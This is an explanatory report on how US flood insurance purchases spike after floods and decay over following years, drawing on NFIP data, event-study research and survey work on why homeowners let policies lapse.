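# Spikes and Decay in Protective Behavior After Disasters

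## What rises and falls after a disaster, and how it is measured

Protective behavior is anything that people, firms or governments do to reduce a future loss or insure against it, such as buying a flood policy, strengthening a building or passing a safety rule. It tends to increase after a disaster and often to fall back within some years. Corey Rabeaux's house in Lafayette, Louisiana, flooded in 2016, 2017 and 2019. After the third flood, he left a six-inch gap below his walls so that he would not have to keep replacing them. He had federal flood insurance, and the federal government and the parish offered to elevate his house for free. Then Halliburton laid him off, and a new pricing plan raised his premium from a few hundred dollars a year to over $1,300. He dropped the policy when the bill came and therefore also lost his claim to the free elevation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Thousands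 in Louisiana drop flood insurance despite more frequent, damaging storms*.

A spike is the rise in protective behavior after a disaster, measured against its level just before. Decay is the return towards that earlier level, and the half-life is the time it takes for half of the spike to disappear. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the number of flood policies in Louisiana rose from 380,000 to 490,000 in one year, fell to 450,000, and rose again after the floods of 2016, according to CBS News' *Harvey's Devastating Flooding Boosts Insurance In Texas*. The spike was therefore 110,000 policies, or 29%. Half of it would have been gone at 435,000, but on these figures the count never fell that low before the next flood raised it. The half-life of the 2005 spike is therefore unknown, which is a common difficulty in places that flood often.

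If a spike loses the same proportion every year, the share left after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life in years. With a half-life of three years, half remains after three years, a quarter after six and an eighth after nine. Real spikes may not decay this regularly. If a spike shrinks by the same amount every year, its half-life is half the time it takes to disappear.

The baseline is the level of protective behavior that would have held without the disaster. Researchers can't observe it, so they usually use the level from the year before the disaster instead. This works well enough when nothing else is changing. In New Jersey, the number of flood policies rose by 2% in the year after Superstorm Sandy (2012), then fell by 7.4% by mid-2018, to roughly 5% below where it began. Decay alone could only have returned the number to its starting level, so the baseline must also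 have been falling. The number of policies nationwide had been declining since 2009.

### How American flood insurance works

Ordinary homeowners insurance in the United States does not cover floods. Private insurers had long thought the risk uninsurable, and in 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now runs. Towns that choose to join must adopt minimum rules on building in their floodplains, and their residents may then buy federal policies. A policy on a house covers up to $250,000 of damage to the building and $100,000 to its contents. More than 22,000 communities took part as of March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Private companies sell most of the policies and settle the claims, but the government bears the risk.

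A flood insurance policy lasts one year. In FloodSmart's *Renewing Flood Insurance*, FEMA reminds insurance agents that policies do not renew automatically and warns that customers may be more likely to drop out in their first two years. A policy lapses when its holder does not renew it, and the number of years the holder keeps it before then is its tenure. Someone who lets a policy lapse and then wants to be insured again must wait 30 days before new cover begins. For most of the program's life, holders also had to pay the whole year's premium at once; Insurance Journal's *Most Popular Flood Headlines This Year* dates the announcement of monthly payments to November 2024. Households therefore have to decide every year whether to pay for flood insurance again, and economists find the program useful partly because they can see how many choose to do so each year.

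If flood insurance premiums jumped after every flood, a change in the number of policies would reflect both people's view of the risk and their reaction to the price. This problem was small for most of the program's history, because FEMA set premiums by sorting properties into about ten national flood zones, and a flood in the house did not change the premium. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that rates rose by an average of 0.61% a year in real terms for houses built after 1975 and 1.49% for older ones between 1996 and 2005, the ten years for which he could get a breakdown. In 2021 FEMA replaced the zones with Risk Rating 2.0, which bases premiums on factors including a home's elevation, distance from the water, value and rebuilding cost. Average premiums rose. Policy counts from before 2021 are therefore much better evidence of what people believe about flood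 risk than later counts.

Property owners in the 100-year floodplain, the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year, must buy flood insurance if a federally regulated lender holds their mortgage or a federal body backs it. Bradt, Kousky and Wing estimate in *Voluntary Purchases and Adverse Selection in the Market for Flood Insurance* that 48.3% of households inside these floodplains had a policy in 2019, against 2.2% outside them, so the requirement evidently leaves many households uninsured. People in high-risk areas who accept federal money to repair a home after a disaster must also keep the property insured from then on. According to FloodSmart's *Why should I renew my policy*, this requirement applies to the property rather than its owner. Sara Morris of Barre, Vermont, received help from FEMA after Tropical Storm Irene in 2011, but the agency turned her down after a later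 flood. *Vermonters Denied FEMA Assistance Due to Flood Insurance Lapses* attributes refusals like hers to the insurance requirement.

That money becomes available after a presidential disaster declaration. To request one, a governor writes to the President, describing the weather and the damage and naming the counties that need help. Presidents have historically granted about three-quarters of such requests for floods. A declaration makes grants available to local governments for clearing debris and repairing public buildings, and it can also make low-interest loans and cash available to residents. Bradt and colleagues put the cash at no more than $33,000 per household and only a few thousand dollars on average.

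Researchers also use disaster declarations to identify floods. Small local floods tend not to receive one, so the results mostly describe large regional floods. Each declaration covers a whole county, including streets that stayed dry.

### Lining up the floods

An event study is a statistical method that lines up many cases by the date of an event and measures what changes before and after it. Suppose one town floods in 1993 and another in 2001. The researcher labels both years zero, so 1994 in the first town and 2002 in the second become year one. The researcher then averages the number of policies per person across the towns for each numbered year and compares it with the average for the year before the flood. Because each year gets its own estimate, the researcher doesn't have to assume in advance how quickly the response fades, or whether it fades at all.

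A plain average would still mislead. The number of flood policies in the country grew from about 2 million in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007, so almost any town would show more insurance after its flood than before, even if the flood had no effect. The estimated effect is therefore the change in each flooded town minus the change over the same calendar years in similar places that had no flood.

This assumes that, once geography and the general trend are accounted for, the year in which a flood strikes a town is a matter of chance. The assumption seems fair for floods. Gallagher found no sign that a flood in one year made another more likely in the next, using data on 643 declared floods across 92% of the counties in his sample. The assumption would be far harder to defend for, say, a data breach at a firm that had neglected its security for years.

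The end of a spike is also hard to date with an event study. Gallagher can no longer distinguish the effect of a flood from zero after nine years, but an effect too small to detect in the noise may remain. With more data, the same spike might appear to last longer. The half-life is less affected by this problem because it depends on the early years, when the effect is large.

### Policies in force, the life of a policy, and worry

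Three measurements turn up in this literature under much the same description, usually some version of "people drop their insurance".

A count of policies in force is the number of policies active in a place at a given time, and take-up is that count as a share of homes or people. Gallagher's results use this type of measure, and he notes that his data do not separate new policies from renewals. A town with 100 policies in each of two years may have kept the same 100 households, or it may have lost 30 and gained 30 others. Counts can also change for purely contractual reasons. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, FEMA gave 6,704 households three-year group policies as part of its disaster aid, and these all ended on the same October day, regardless of their holders' views on flood risk.

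Researchers separately measure how long individual policies last by following each one from purchase until it ends. Of 841,000 new policies that the NFIP issued in 2001, 73% were still in force a year later, according to figures from the economist Howard Kunreuther reported in Carrier Management (2013). Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, examined the program's whole portfolio for 2001 to 2009 and found that new policies had a median tenure of two to four years.

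That median covers all new policies, including those that people bought in dry years because a mortgage lender required them, so it does not measure how long a spike lasts. When a family sells its house, its policy ends, and the buyer may start another the same week, which shortens tenure without changing the number of policies. The national count rose for decades while individual policies were turning over quickly. Short tenure makes decay possible, since a spike in policies that last three years will disappear unless other people buy new ones, but it does not show that decay occurred.

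Researchers also measure stated worry, by asking people how likely or how frightening they think a flood is. Worry and insurance don't always go together. Rabeaux knows that his house is always at risk and has no policy, while a borrower who never thinks about floods may hold one for thirty years because the bank requires it. A drop in the number of policies is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped worrying, since it can have other causes. According to infonews.ca, when policies fell in the Houston area before Harvey, the head of the NFIP, Roy Wright, blamed much of the drop on Congress' 2012 decision to raise premiums, while other experts said that people had stopped worrying because the last big storm was 16 years earlier.

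### Percent and percentage points

Bradt and colleagues found that 3.9% of housing units in the continental United States had an NFIP policy in 2019. Gallagher estimates that take-up rises by 9% at its peak after a flood. Where 3.9% of homes are insured, a 9% increase would raise the share by 0.35 percentage points, to about 4.25%. In a town of 10,000 homes, the number of policies would rise from 390 to about 425, whereas an increase of nine percentage points would raise it to 1,290.

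The same percentage change in policies also changes take-up by different amounts, depending on how many homes were already insured. A 9% increase in policies would raise take-up from 48.3% to 52.6% inside the mapped floodplains, where insurance is common, but only from 2.2% to 2.4% outside them. CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance* reports that 7% of Texas homes have flood insurance and that the number of policies fell 7% over the past year, which lowered take-up by about half a percentage point.

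Flood insurance take-up rates are not always comparable, because their denominators differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Millions facing flood risks lack coverage as federal insurance costs climb* (2026) gives national take-up as 2.4% of all properties, while the 2019 figure of 3.9% is a share of housing units. Comparing the two overstates the decline, since the number of policies fell by only about a tenth in five years, to 4.5 million.

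### Why the response fades, and why its length matters

There are four main explanations of these patterns. The first is that people forget the disaster, so a repeat comes to seem unlikely and the premium starts to look like wasted money. The second is that people learn, but from a short record, so a flood sharply raises their estimate of the risk and each year without one lowers it again. The third is that lenders' rules, the conditions on disaster aid and the size of the premium determine who is insured, whatever people remember or believe. The fourth is that institutions can make a response last through lock-in, which means putting a protective measure into a law, contract, budget or physical structure so that it continues unless someone acts to end it.

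A single case is seldom enough to choose between these explanations. Alberto Castañeda, who lives outside Houston, let his policy lapse a little over two months before Harvey flooded his home with more than two feet of water. He had gone ten years without a claim, which fits the first two explanations, and he wanted the money to expand his restaurant business, which fits the third. He has since bought insurance again. Automatic renewal might have kept him covered, and Gallagher suggests such contracts to keep purchases at the level they reach just after a flood.

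How long the response lasts matters to reformers who plan to wait for the next disaster and use the attention it brings. A revised flood map takes three to five years or more to produce, but half of new flood policies are dropped within two to four years. A household that buys insurance in the month after a flood may well have dropped it by the time the new map shows that it needs coverage. If a reform takes twice the spike's half-life to prepare, three-quarters of the spike will be gone before the reform is ready. In the year of Harvey, FEMA set a "moonshot goal" of doubling the number of insured structures from 4 million to 8 million by 2022. Four years after that deadline, the program has 4.5 million policies.

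The same question of timing applies to AI warning shots, which are AI incidents short of catastrophe that show a danger plainly enough that people might act on it. The incidents of 2026 are recent candidates.

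## Flood insurance after floods: how large the rise is and how long it lasts

Gallagher estimated that the rise in flood insurance after a flood peaks at about 9% and is no longer detectable after nine years. He used yearly counts of federal flood policies from 1980 to 2007 for each village, town or city in the program. Later researchers have mostly found shorter spikes, though they found a much longer one in one part of New York. Their estimates differ partly because they used different rules for which places had flooded and which policies to count.

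### Which communities flooded

A disaster declaration includes the dry parts of a county, so Gallagher identified damaged communities from the locations recorded in claims for federal repair money. He obtained more than 800,000 claims for 1990 to 2007 through a freedom-of-information request and counted a community as hit if at least one claim was for damage there. Only 32% of communities in declared counties were hit by this definition.

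The definition is crude. A town counts as hit if a single culvert washed out, but not if its houses flooded and its public property escaped damage. Both the flooded and dry groups therefore include misclassified towns, which probably makes the measured rise smaller than the true one.

The claims went back only to 1990, so Gallagher built two panels of data. The 1990–2007 panel covers 10,841 communities and relies on the claims. The 1980–2007 panel covers 9,607 communities and treats every community in a declared county as flooded. The longer panel is less precise about place, but Gallagher could use it to account for floods before 1980, because records of county declarations begin in 1958.

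### The regression

For each panel he estimated this equation:

ln *y*(*c*,*t*) = Σ *β*(*τ*) *W*(*c*,*t*,*τ*) + *α*(*c*) + *γ*(*s*,*t*) + *ε*(*c*,*t*)

Here *y* is the number of flood policies per person in community *c* in year *t*. *W* equals 1 if the community flooded exactly *τ* years earlier and 0 otherwise, and a negative *τ* means the flood is still to come. The sum runs over all values of *τ*. Gallagher wanted to estimate *β*(*τ*), the change in insurance *τ* years after a flood. He set *β*(−1) to zero, so the other values measure changes from the year before the flood. Because the equation uses the logarithm of *y*, a *β* of 0.09 means roughly 9% more policies per person.

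The constant *α*(*c*) for each community controls for features that do not change, such as its average rainfall or the share of its land in the floodplain. The constant *γ*(*s*,*t*) for each state *s* in each year *t* controls for anything that affects the whole state at once, such as a recession. The term *ε* is the unexplained remainder.

Many places flood more than once. The median county had three declared floods in the 18 years of the shorter panel. Hazlehurst, Georgia, flooded in 1991 and 2004, so in 2000 it was nine years past one flood and four years short of another. The equation adds an effect for each flood, which assumes that the response to one flood does not depend on how recently the previous one occurred.

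### A rise of 8%, then 9%, then a slow fall

In the shorter panel, take-up was flat in the years before a flood. This matters because a town that was already buying more insurance might have continued to do so without a flood. Take-up was 8% above the previous year's level in the year of the flood and peaked at 9% above that level the following year. The peak may have come a year later partly because a flood in November leaves little time to buy insurance that year. Take-up then declined steadily but remained detectably above its pre-flood level for nine years.

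The estimates for the end of that period are based on fewer floods than those for the beginning, because the data stopped in 2007 and only communities that flooded by 1998 could be observed nine years later. Gallagher combined all the years beyond the tenth into a single estimate for the same reason.

The longer panel produced the same peak of 9% in the year after the flood. When Gallagher ran it without accounting for floods before 1980, the rise was one to two percentage points smaller and faded sooner. If a town flooded in 1978 and still had extra policies in 1980, a researcher who doesn't know about the 1978 flood will take that high level as normal and underestimate how much the next flood adds. The 1990–2007 panel has this weakness because Gallagher had no record of which communities were hit before 1990, so its estimates are probably a little low.

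Gallagher (2014), in *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk*, describes the same rise and fall in flood insurance after a community's first and second floods in the period. He attributes the pattern to people giving too little weight to older floods. He takes the repetition as evidence against another explanation for the decline, that towns build defenses after a flood and their residents then need less insurance. Most of the country's large flood-control projects were also complete before 1980.

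Gallagher does not report a half-life, but his results allow a rough estimate. If the rise in take-up shrank in a straight line from its peak in year one to zero in year nine, half of it would be gone about four years after the peak. The true half-life may be somewhat longer, since the effect was still distinguishable from zero in the ninth year.

### Why other estimates are shorter

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, found that where flood insurance is voluntary, a declared flood raised take-up by 7% the following year, and that the effect was gone after five years. Assuming the same straight-line decline, the half-life is about two years, half of Gallagher's. The effect faded sooner in states that do not border the Atlantic or the Gulf of Mexico.

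The two studies find rises of fairly similar size and disagree mainly about how long they last. The difference in size may explain some of the difference in duration. With a half-life of four years, a rise that starts at 7% falls to any given level about a year and a half before one that starts at 9%, so it becomes indistinguishable from noise sooner.

The estimates also depend on the choice of comparison. When Gallagher replaced his separate constants for each state and year with national ones, the estimated rise in the flood year was about two percentage points larger, but the effect lasted one year less. Together, this choice and the decision to ignore earlier floods can change the estimated duration by a year or more, even though homeowners' behavior is the same.

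The unit of analysis is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Choi and colleagues report differences between counties, and a county average should shrink the measured effect because it mixes flooded towns with dry ones, where the response is weaker. But Gallagher found the same 9% peak whether he identified the damaged towns or counted whole counties as flooded. He adjusted for earlier floods in the longer panel, which may have hidden some of the dilution, but probably not all of it.

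Gallagher counted every policy, including those required by lenders or as a condition of disaster aid. He calculates that 97% of homeowners with flood insurance buy it by choice. This looks high, given that Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that 61.1% of policies in 2009 were inside the 100-year floodplain, where many mortgage holders must buy insurance. If required policies last longer than voluntary ones, including them would lengthen the measured spike.

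Evidence from New York suggests the difference can also be reversed. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, compared neighborhoods inside the city's 100-year floodplain with those just outside it after Superstorm Sandy. Before the storm, residents inside the floodplain bought about 78 policies a year for every 100 houses, while those within 250 meters of its edge bought about 26. Sandy flooded roughly 30% of the buildings in that outer strip. Insurance rose sharply in both areas. Inside the floodplain, the increase had disappeared after three years, which Petkov and Ortega attribute to the insurance conditions on disaster aid. The increase persisted outside the floodplain, where insurance was not required.

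They describe that increase as lasting a decade or more, although they leave out 2022 and so have only nine full years of data after the storm. Even so, it is the longest-lasting response in this literature. They think it lasted because many people in the outer strip had never been flooded before and changed their minds about the risk, and because policies there were cheap enough to keep. This is one storm in one city, and the national results for voluntary purchases suggest a much faster decay. But it shows that an average duration of five or nine years can include places where the response hardly faded.

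Choi and colleagues also found that a flood had a substantially larger effect if another had occurred in the previous year. If so, Gallagher's equation is too simple for floods in quick succession, because it only adds their separate effects. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond to each flood independently and then return to their earlier behavior.

### How long buyers keep their policies

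These estimates all concern the number of policies in a place, but Michel-Kerjan and colleagues followed individual policies by their identification numbers. Of the 841,000 new policies issued in 2001, 49.5% were still in force after two years and 19.6% after eight.

Dividing each year's share by the previous year's gives the renewal rate, the proportion of remaining policyholders who stayed another year.

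| Years after purchase | Share of 2001 policies still in force | Renewal rate in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 73% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 39% | 79% |
| 4 | 33% | 85% |
| 5 | 29% | 88% |
| 6 | 25% | 86% |
| 7 | 22% | 88% |
| 8 | 19.6% | 89% |

From the second year to the eighth, the average annual renewal rate was (19.6/49.5)^(1/6), or about 86%. About 425,000 policyholders left in the first two years and about 250,000 in the next six. If policyholders had kept leaving at the first-year rate, 8% of the policies would have lasted eight years instead of almost 20%.

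New buyers therefore seem to be a mixture of people who drop their insurance after a year or two and people who renew for a long time. As the first group leaves, the renewal rate among those who remain rises, even if no individual becomes more likely to renew. Renewing may also become a habit, so that the same person is less likely to leave in year six than in year one. The survival figures can't separate these two explanations.

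The 2001 buyers' low renewal rate in the second year fits neither explanation. If the least committed holders leave first, or if renewing becomes a habit, the rate should be higher in the second year than in the first. It was for people who bought between 2003 and 2007. Of these, 73% to 78% renewed after the first year, and 78% to 84% of those renewed again after the second. But among the 2002 buyers, an unusually low 67% renewed after the first year. Both the 2001 and 2002 groups therefore lost about a third of their policyholders between 2002 and 2003, so the cause was probably something about that year's renewals, not the age of the policies.

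Some of the people whose policies ended in the first year had moved, since selling a house ends the policy. In the national surveys that Michel-Kerjan and colleagues used, an average of 15.6% of people said they had lived somewhere else a year earlier. If new policyholders moved that often, moving would explain at most 16 of the 27 percentage points lost in the first year. The remaining losses came from people who stayed in their homes and dropped the policy. The researchers suspect that lenders are partly responsible, because banks ask for proof of flood insurance when they issue a mortgage but may not check that the borrower renews it.

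After the second year, about 14% of policyholders left each year. Many of these established holders evidently chose to drop their insurance. Although 14% is close to the share of the population that moves each year, homeowners move less often than renters, and Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, cite evidence that home sales accounted for only about a third of the policies that lapsed after earlier price increases.

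### Buyers after Katrina, and people with claims

Few of the 2001 buyers were responding to a disaster, so the 2006 purchases are better evidence of how long people keep insurance they buy after one. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, the number of policies in force grew by 14.3%, three to four times as fast as in earlier years, and 1.3 million policies were new. After three years, 48% of those new policies remained, compared with 55% of the policies bought in 2004. The storm may not explain the difference, because people who bought in 2007 left about as quickly. After two years, 58% of them remained, compared with 59% of the 2006 buyers.

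Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also looked at policyholders who made a claim in their first year. On average they kept their policies no longer than other policyholders, but those with small claims, below 10% of the policy's limit, stayed longer than people with no claim, while those with claims above 75% of the limit left sooner. A small payment may persuade people that insurance is a good investment. After a very large loss, the house may be unlivable, or the family may not want to return. The researchers also suggest that some people think a second flood is unlikely so soon after a bad one.

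The 9% rise Gallagher measured is the net change in policies, so policies lost when families left wrecked homes offset some of their neighbors' purchases. More households could have bought insurance in response to the flood than the 9% figure reflects.

If the extra buyers after a flood renewed at the same rates as the buyers of 2001, and nobody replaced those who left, a rise of 9% would shrink to 4.5% after two years, 3% after four and less than 2% after eight. Gallagher's straight line instead gives a half-life of about four years. This slower decline means that either people who buy after a flood stay longer than ordinary buyers, which the Katrina figures do not support, or other residents keep buying for some years and replace part of the loss.

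### Why so many policies are old

Close to 30% of the single-family flood insurance policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old, according to an analysis in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. That figure is hard to reconcile with a median tenure of two to four years. The article presents it as a correction to the common belief that people keep flood insurance only briefly.

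The two findings are compatible because they describe different groups. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues started with everyone who bought a policy in a given year. The 2012 figures cover everyone who had a policy at a given moment, and people who keep their policies longer are more likely to be counted at any one time. Similarly, a hotel with a few permanent residents may record mostly one-night stays over a year, even though residents make up a good share of the people there on any evening.

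The renewal rates of the 2001 buyers are enough to produce the 2012 result. If the same number of people bought policies each year and left at the rates in the table, and 86% of the remaining policyholders renewed each year after the eighth, about 31% of the policies in force would be more than six years old. The program can therefore have a large share of long-term policyholders even though most new buyers leave within a few years.

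Long-held policies are more common in floodplains than outside them. In 2012, policies more than six years old made up 41% of policies in coastal floodplains exposed to storm surge, just under 35% in inland floodplains, and about 23% outside both the 100-year and 500-year floodplains. This suggests that people keep insurance longer where the risk is higher and lenders require it, but Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference in tenure between high-risk and other areas.

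Part of the answer may be that policies outside the floodplains were newer. Annual purchases of new policies there rose from 299,000 in 2001 to 664,000 in 2006, but only from 542,000 to 635,000 inside the floodplains. A surge of recent buyers lowers the share of old policies even if everyone renews at the same rate.

More recent evidence from one state, Connecticut, points to a real difference. Towe, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Flood Insurance-Pricing, Coverage, and Distributional Impacts for Underserved Communities*, followed 28,214 policies on single-family homes along the state's shore from 2009 to March 2022. FEMA removes addresses from its public records, so they linked records across years by construction date, policy start date and small census area. With other factors held constant, policyholders outside the 100-year floodplain left at more than twice the rate of those in the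 most exposed coastal zone.

The average Connecticut policy had 6.7 renewals, compared with a median of two to four years, partly because the few people who keep their policies for decades raise the average. The study also included policies that were already years old when its records began in 2009, but not those from the same earlier years that had already lapsed. Even so, 63% of the policies in the study had lapsed by its end.

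### Tenure in 2026

The federal program now has an unusually high share of long-term customers. In Neptune Flood's *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* (2026), policyholders of five years or more account for 62% of contracts. The renewal rates of the 2001 buyers would imply about 42%. Neptune is a private insurer that competes with the program and argues in the same document that the government should stop writing new policies, but it used FEMA's data.

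The annual lapse rate is 13.1%, according to Neptune. In the 2000s it was probably nearer 20%, since new policies made up 21.3% of the total each year while the total usually grew by no more than 4%. The drop may have causes other than greater loyalty among buyers. Only about 329,000 new policies began in 2025, some 9% of the total, so fewer policyholders are in the early years, when lapses are most common. Sales also stopped for 43 days that autumn, when the program's legal authority expired. Many long-standing policyholders still pay less than a new customer would for the same house, which gives them a reason to stay, and only 7.4% of these discounted policies lapse in a year.

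Gallagher could treat the federal count as a count of all flood insurance because the private market was then negligible. That market has since grown. Clark (2026), in a presentation for the insurance broker Marsh, counts 540,000 private residential policies at the end of 2025. He says that the total number of flood policies has been stable since 2021 as customers moved from the federal program to private insurers. Gourevitch and colleagues found less substitution. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the program lost 224,000 residential policies and private insurers gained 75,000, a net loss of 149,000. They could not tell whether the private customers had switched or had never been insured before. A researcher who repeated Gallagher's study on a flood of the 2020s would need to count private policies too, because some households that leave the federal program will only have changed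 insurer.

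## The view that people forget

Flood insurance can decline for years in a town where the river is as dangerous as ever. The psychological explanation is that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall or imagine it, and a disaster gets harder to recall as time passes. In *Decision processes, rationality and adjustment to natural hazards*, Slovic, Kunreuther and White (1974) argued that technical solutions would not be enough unless policymakers understood how people living with a hazard make decisions. Slovic later explained in *Perception of risk from asteroid impact* that the three were reinterpreting earlier fieldwork by geographers using new research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. That research fitted Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people cannot process everything relevant to a decision and so act on a simplified picture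 of the world.

### From the flood to the lapse

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability" for the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* that the habit usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But recent and upsetting events are also easy to recall, even when they are rare. So after a flood, another one feels likely, and people buy insurance.

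The same thing can happen when the risk has not changed. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) cites a Manhattan breast cancer screening clinic that received 30 to 40 calls a day. After the press reported the mastectomies of Betty Ford and Happy Rockefeller in 1974, it received as many as 400. Doctors had already published detailed evidence that early detection improved the chances of recovery, but news of the two famous patients led far more women to seek screening.

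Memory and emotion then weaken. Robert Meyer and Kunreuther call this amnesia in their 2017 book *The Ostrich Paradox*, and a summary from Wharton (2020) defines it as "a tendency to forget too quickly the lessons of past disasters". The word is a little misleading, because few people forget that their house flooded. The theory only requires that they recall the flood less readily and with less emotion when the renewal notice arrives.

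A few dry years are very weak evidence that a house is safe, even though each one seems to confirm it. Ten years in a row will be dry about 90% of the time if the chance of a flood is 1% a year, and about 95% of the time if the chance is 0.5%. After ten dry years, a homeowner can therefore barely tell the two risks apart. People tend to miss this. Slovic and his co-authors describe an experiment in which many Stanford undergraduates did not understand that larger samples are more reliable.

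Dams can make the problem worse by lengthening the time between floods. The federal government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936, yet average annual losses kept rising. Slovic and colleagues attribute the rise to a false sense of security that encouraged building on floodplains. Pennsylvania had about 66 dams in the area where Tropical Storm Agnes did more than $3 billion of damage in 1972.

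Finally, an insurance policy that has never paid a claim looks like wasted money to people who treat insurance as an investment. In Wharton's *The Ostrich Paradox* (2023), Meyer and Kunreuther observe that people often buy insurance only after a disaster and cancel a few years later if they haven't made a claim. Kunreuther and his co-authors wanted insurance agents to teach clients that "the biggest return on their coverage is not to have any return at all".

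### What 3,000 homeowners said in 1974

The main fieldwork behind this view is the survey that Kunreuther and colleagues ran in the spring and summer of 1974, two years after Agnes and three years after the San Fernando earthquake. Interviewers spoke to 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. Because the researchers chose the sample so that about half would be insured, the results show how insured and uninsured people differed, but not how common insurance was.

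They proposed that homeowners decide about insurance in three stages. A homeowner must first see the hazard as a problem, then learn that insurance exists, and only then consider whether it is worth buying. Someone who doesn't see the hazard as a problem will not buy a policy even at a bargain price. Almost three-quarters of the homeowners in flood areas had not known of any flood problem in the neighborhood when they moved in. Of those who had since come to see flooding as a problem, two-thirds said that experience had changed their minds.

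With other factors held constant, people who had been through one disaster in their current home were 18 percentage points more likely to call the hazard a serious problem, and those who had been through several were 37 points more likely. Homeowners with severe flood losses were also more likely to have insurance. Of those who had lost more than $10,000, 83% had a policy, compared with 48% of those with no flood damage. The losses counted were those from before the homeowner bought the policy or, for those without one, before the interview.

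Small losses had much less effect. A man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had two feet of water in his basement in September 1971 and decided he could tolerate that, since the water would probably never get higher. He had no insurance when Agnes arrived nine months later. The geographer Robert Kates had concluded from an earlier study of a Tennessee town that "men on flood plains appear to be very much prisoners of their experience". Kates thought that recent floods set an upper limit on the losses people worried about, which would mean that a mild flood can reassure them.

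Flood insurance sales show how quickly people respond to a flood. Plainfield, Clark and Cranford in New Jersey flooded on August 2 and 3, 1973. Residents of the three towns bought 783 flood policies that year, 508 of them (65%) in August and September.

The survey is much weaker evidence about the fall, because it was a single round of interviews and the researchers could not track whether anyone's concern faded. Some homeowners described the process themselves. One was guessing about other people, imagining a family who bought a house in a flooded area and let the insurance lapse: "Like in two years nothing happened, and they wouldn't renew. And then boom."

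The survey comes closest to measuring the fall when it compares long-standing residents with newcomers. In the riskiest coastal areas, each extra year in the house lowered the chance that a homeowner saw flooding as a serious problem by about a third of a percentage point. In earthquake areas the drop was 0.4 points a year, or about ten points over 25 years. These declines are small, but they are what one would expect if uneventful years reassure people. Along rivers, however, long-standing residents were slightly more concerned than newcomers.

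The survey also linked having insurance to knowing someone with a policy, a factor that has little to do with memory. Compared with homeowners who neither saw the hazard as serious nor knew a policyholder, those who only saw the hazard as serious were 18 percentage points more likely to have insurance, those who only knew a policyholder were 24 points more likely, and those who met both conditions were 55 points more likely. The researchers could not tell whether people discussed insurance before or after buying it. But if neighbors do persuade each other, one household dropping its policy could make others more likely to drop theirs, and coverage in a town could then fall faster than residents forget the disaster.

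### Rare losses in the laboratory

Besides the memory of a flood, money trouble, pressure from a lender or a new baby may affect whether people buy insurance. An experimenter can remove these complications by telling subjects the odds and the stakes. Kunreuther and his co-authors ran experiments in which they varied the probability and size of a loss but kept the premium and the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the amount) constant. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $100.

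Standard economic theory predicts that people who dislike risk will be more willing to insure against the rarer, larger loss, since it would hurt them more. The experiments did not support this prediction, and subjects often behaved as if a small probability were zero. The researchers concluded that when the probability of a disaster falls below some threshold, people do not think about its consequences at all and so do not consider insurance.

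This finding concerns people's indifference before a disaster, but it also suggests how their response could end. If a flood raises a household's perceived risk above the threshold and that perception fades over the years, the household will drop its insurance quite suddenly. If households fell below the threshold in different years, the total number insured would decline gradually, as Gallagher measured.

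Later research complicates this account. *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* found that residents of New York City's floodplain overestimated the probability of a flood and underestimated the damage it would do. Availability and worry did affect their perceptions, as the psychological view predicts. But people who overestimate the probability of a flood are not treating it as zero, so their failure to protect themselves must come partly from expecting too little damage.

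Andrew Royal, of Resources for the Future, had subjects choose repeatedly whether to insure against a flood risk. Their choices were linked from one round to the next in a way that the other explanations he considered could not account for, which suggests inertia. Inertia is also one of Meyer and Kunreuther's six biases. It keeps people from buying insurance before a flood and from renewing it afterward, since federal policies do not renew automatically.

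### Can dropping a policy be sensible?

A household that is short of money may have good reason to stop paying for flood insurance. It has to pay the premium this year for a flood that will probably not come, while someone who can't pay for a car repair may lose a job next week. One man in the survey's group interviews said that a blue-collar worker living payday to payday cannot suddenly find $200 for a policy. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues accept that flood insurance competes with a family's other expenses, although they think biases and short memories matter too.

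Kunreuther and his co-authors reply that income made little difference. With other factors held constant, homeowners earning more than $25,000 were only five percentage points more likely to have insurance than those earning $10,000 or less. Almost two-thirds of the uninsured in flood areas had never thought about buying a policy, and the main reason people gave for not intending to buy one was that they did not need it. Half of the uninsured who had a free choice expected some damage but could not estimate either the premium or the probability of a loss. These people seem unlikely to have weighed the cost and found it too high.

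Many of those who could give figures made choices that their own figures did not support. When the researchers compared each person's estimates of the premium and the chance of a flood, insurance was a bargain for over 40% of the uninsured in flood areas. For almost 30% of the insured, the price was more than ten times what their own estimate of the risk justified.

This reply is convincing about people who never buy insurance but less so about people who drop it, because a household that has paid for two years knows what the premium is. Insurance was also cheap in 1974, when the government heavily subsidized it and homeowners spoke of paying about $60 a year, compared with Corey Rabeaux's bill of over $1,300.

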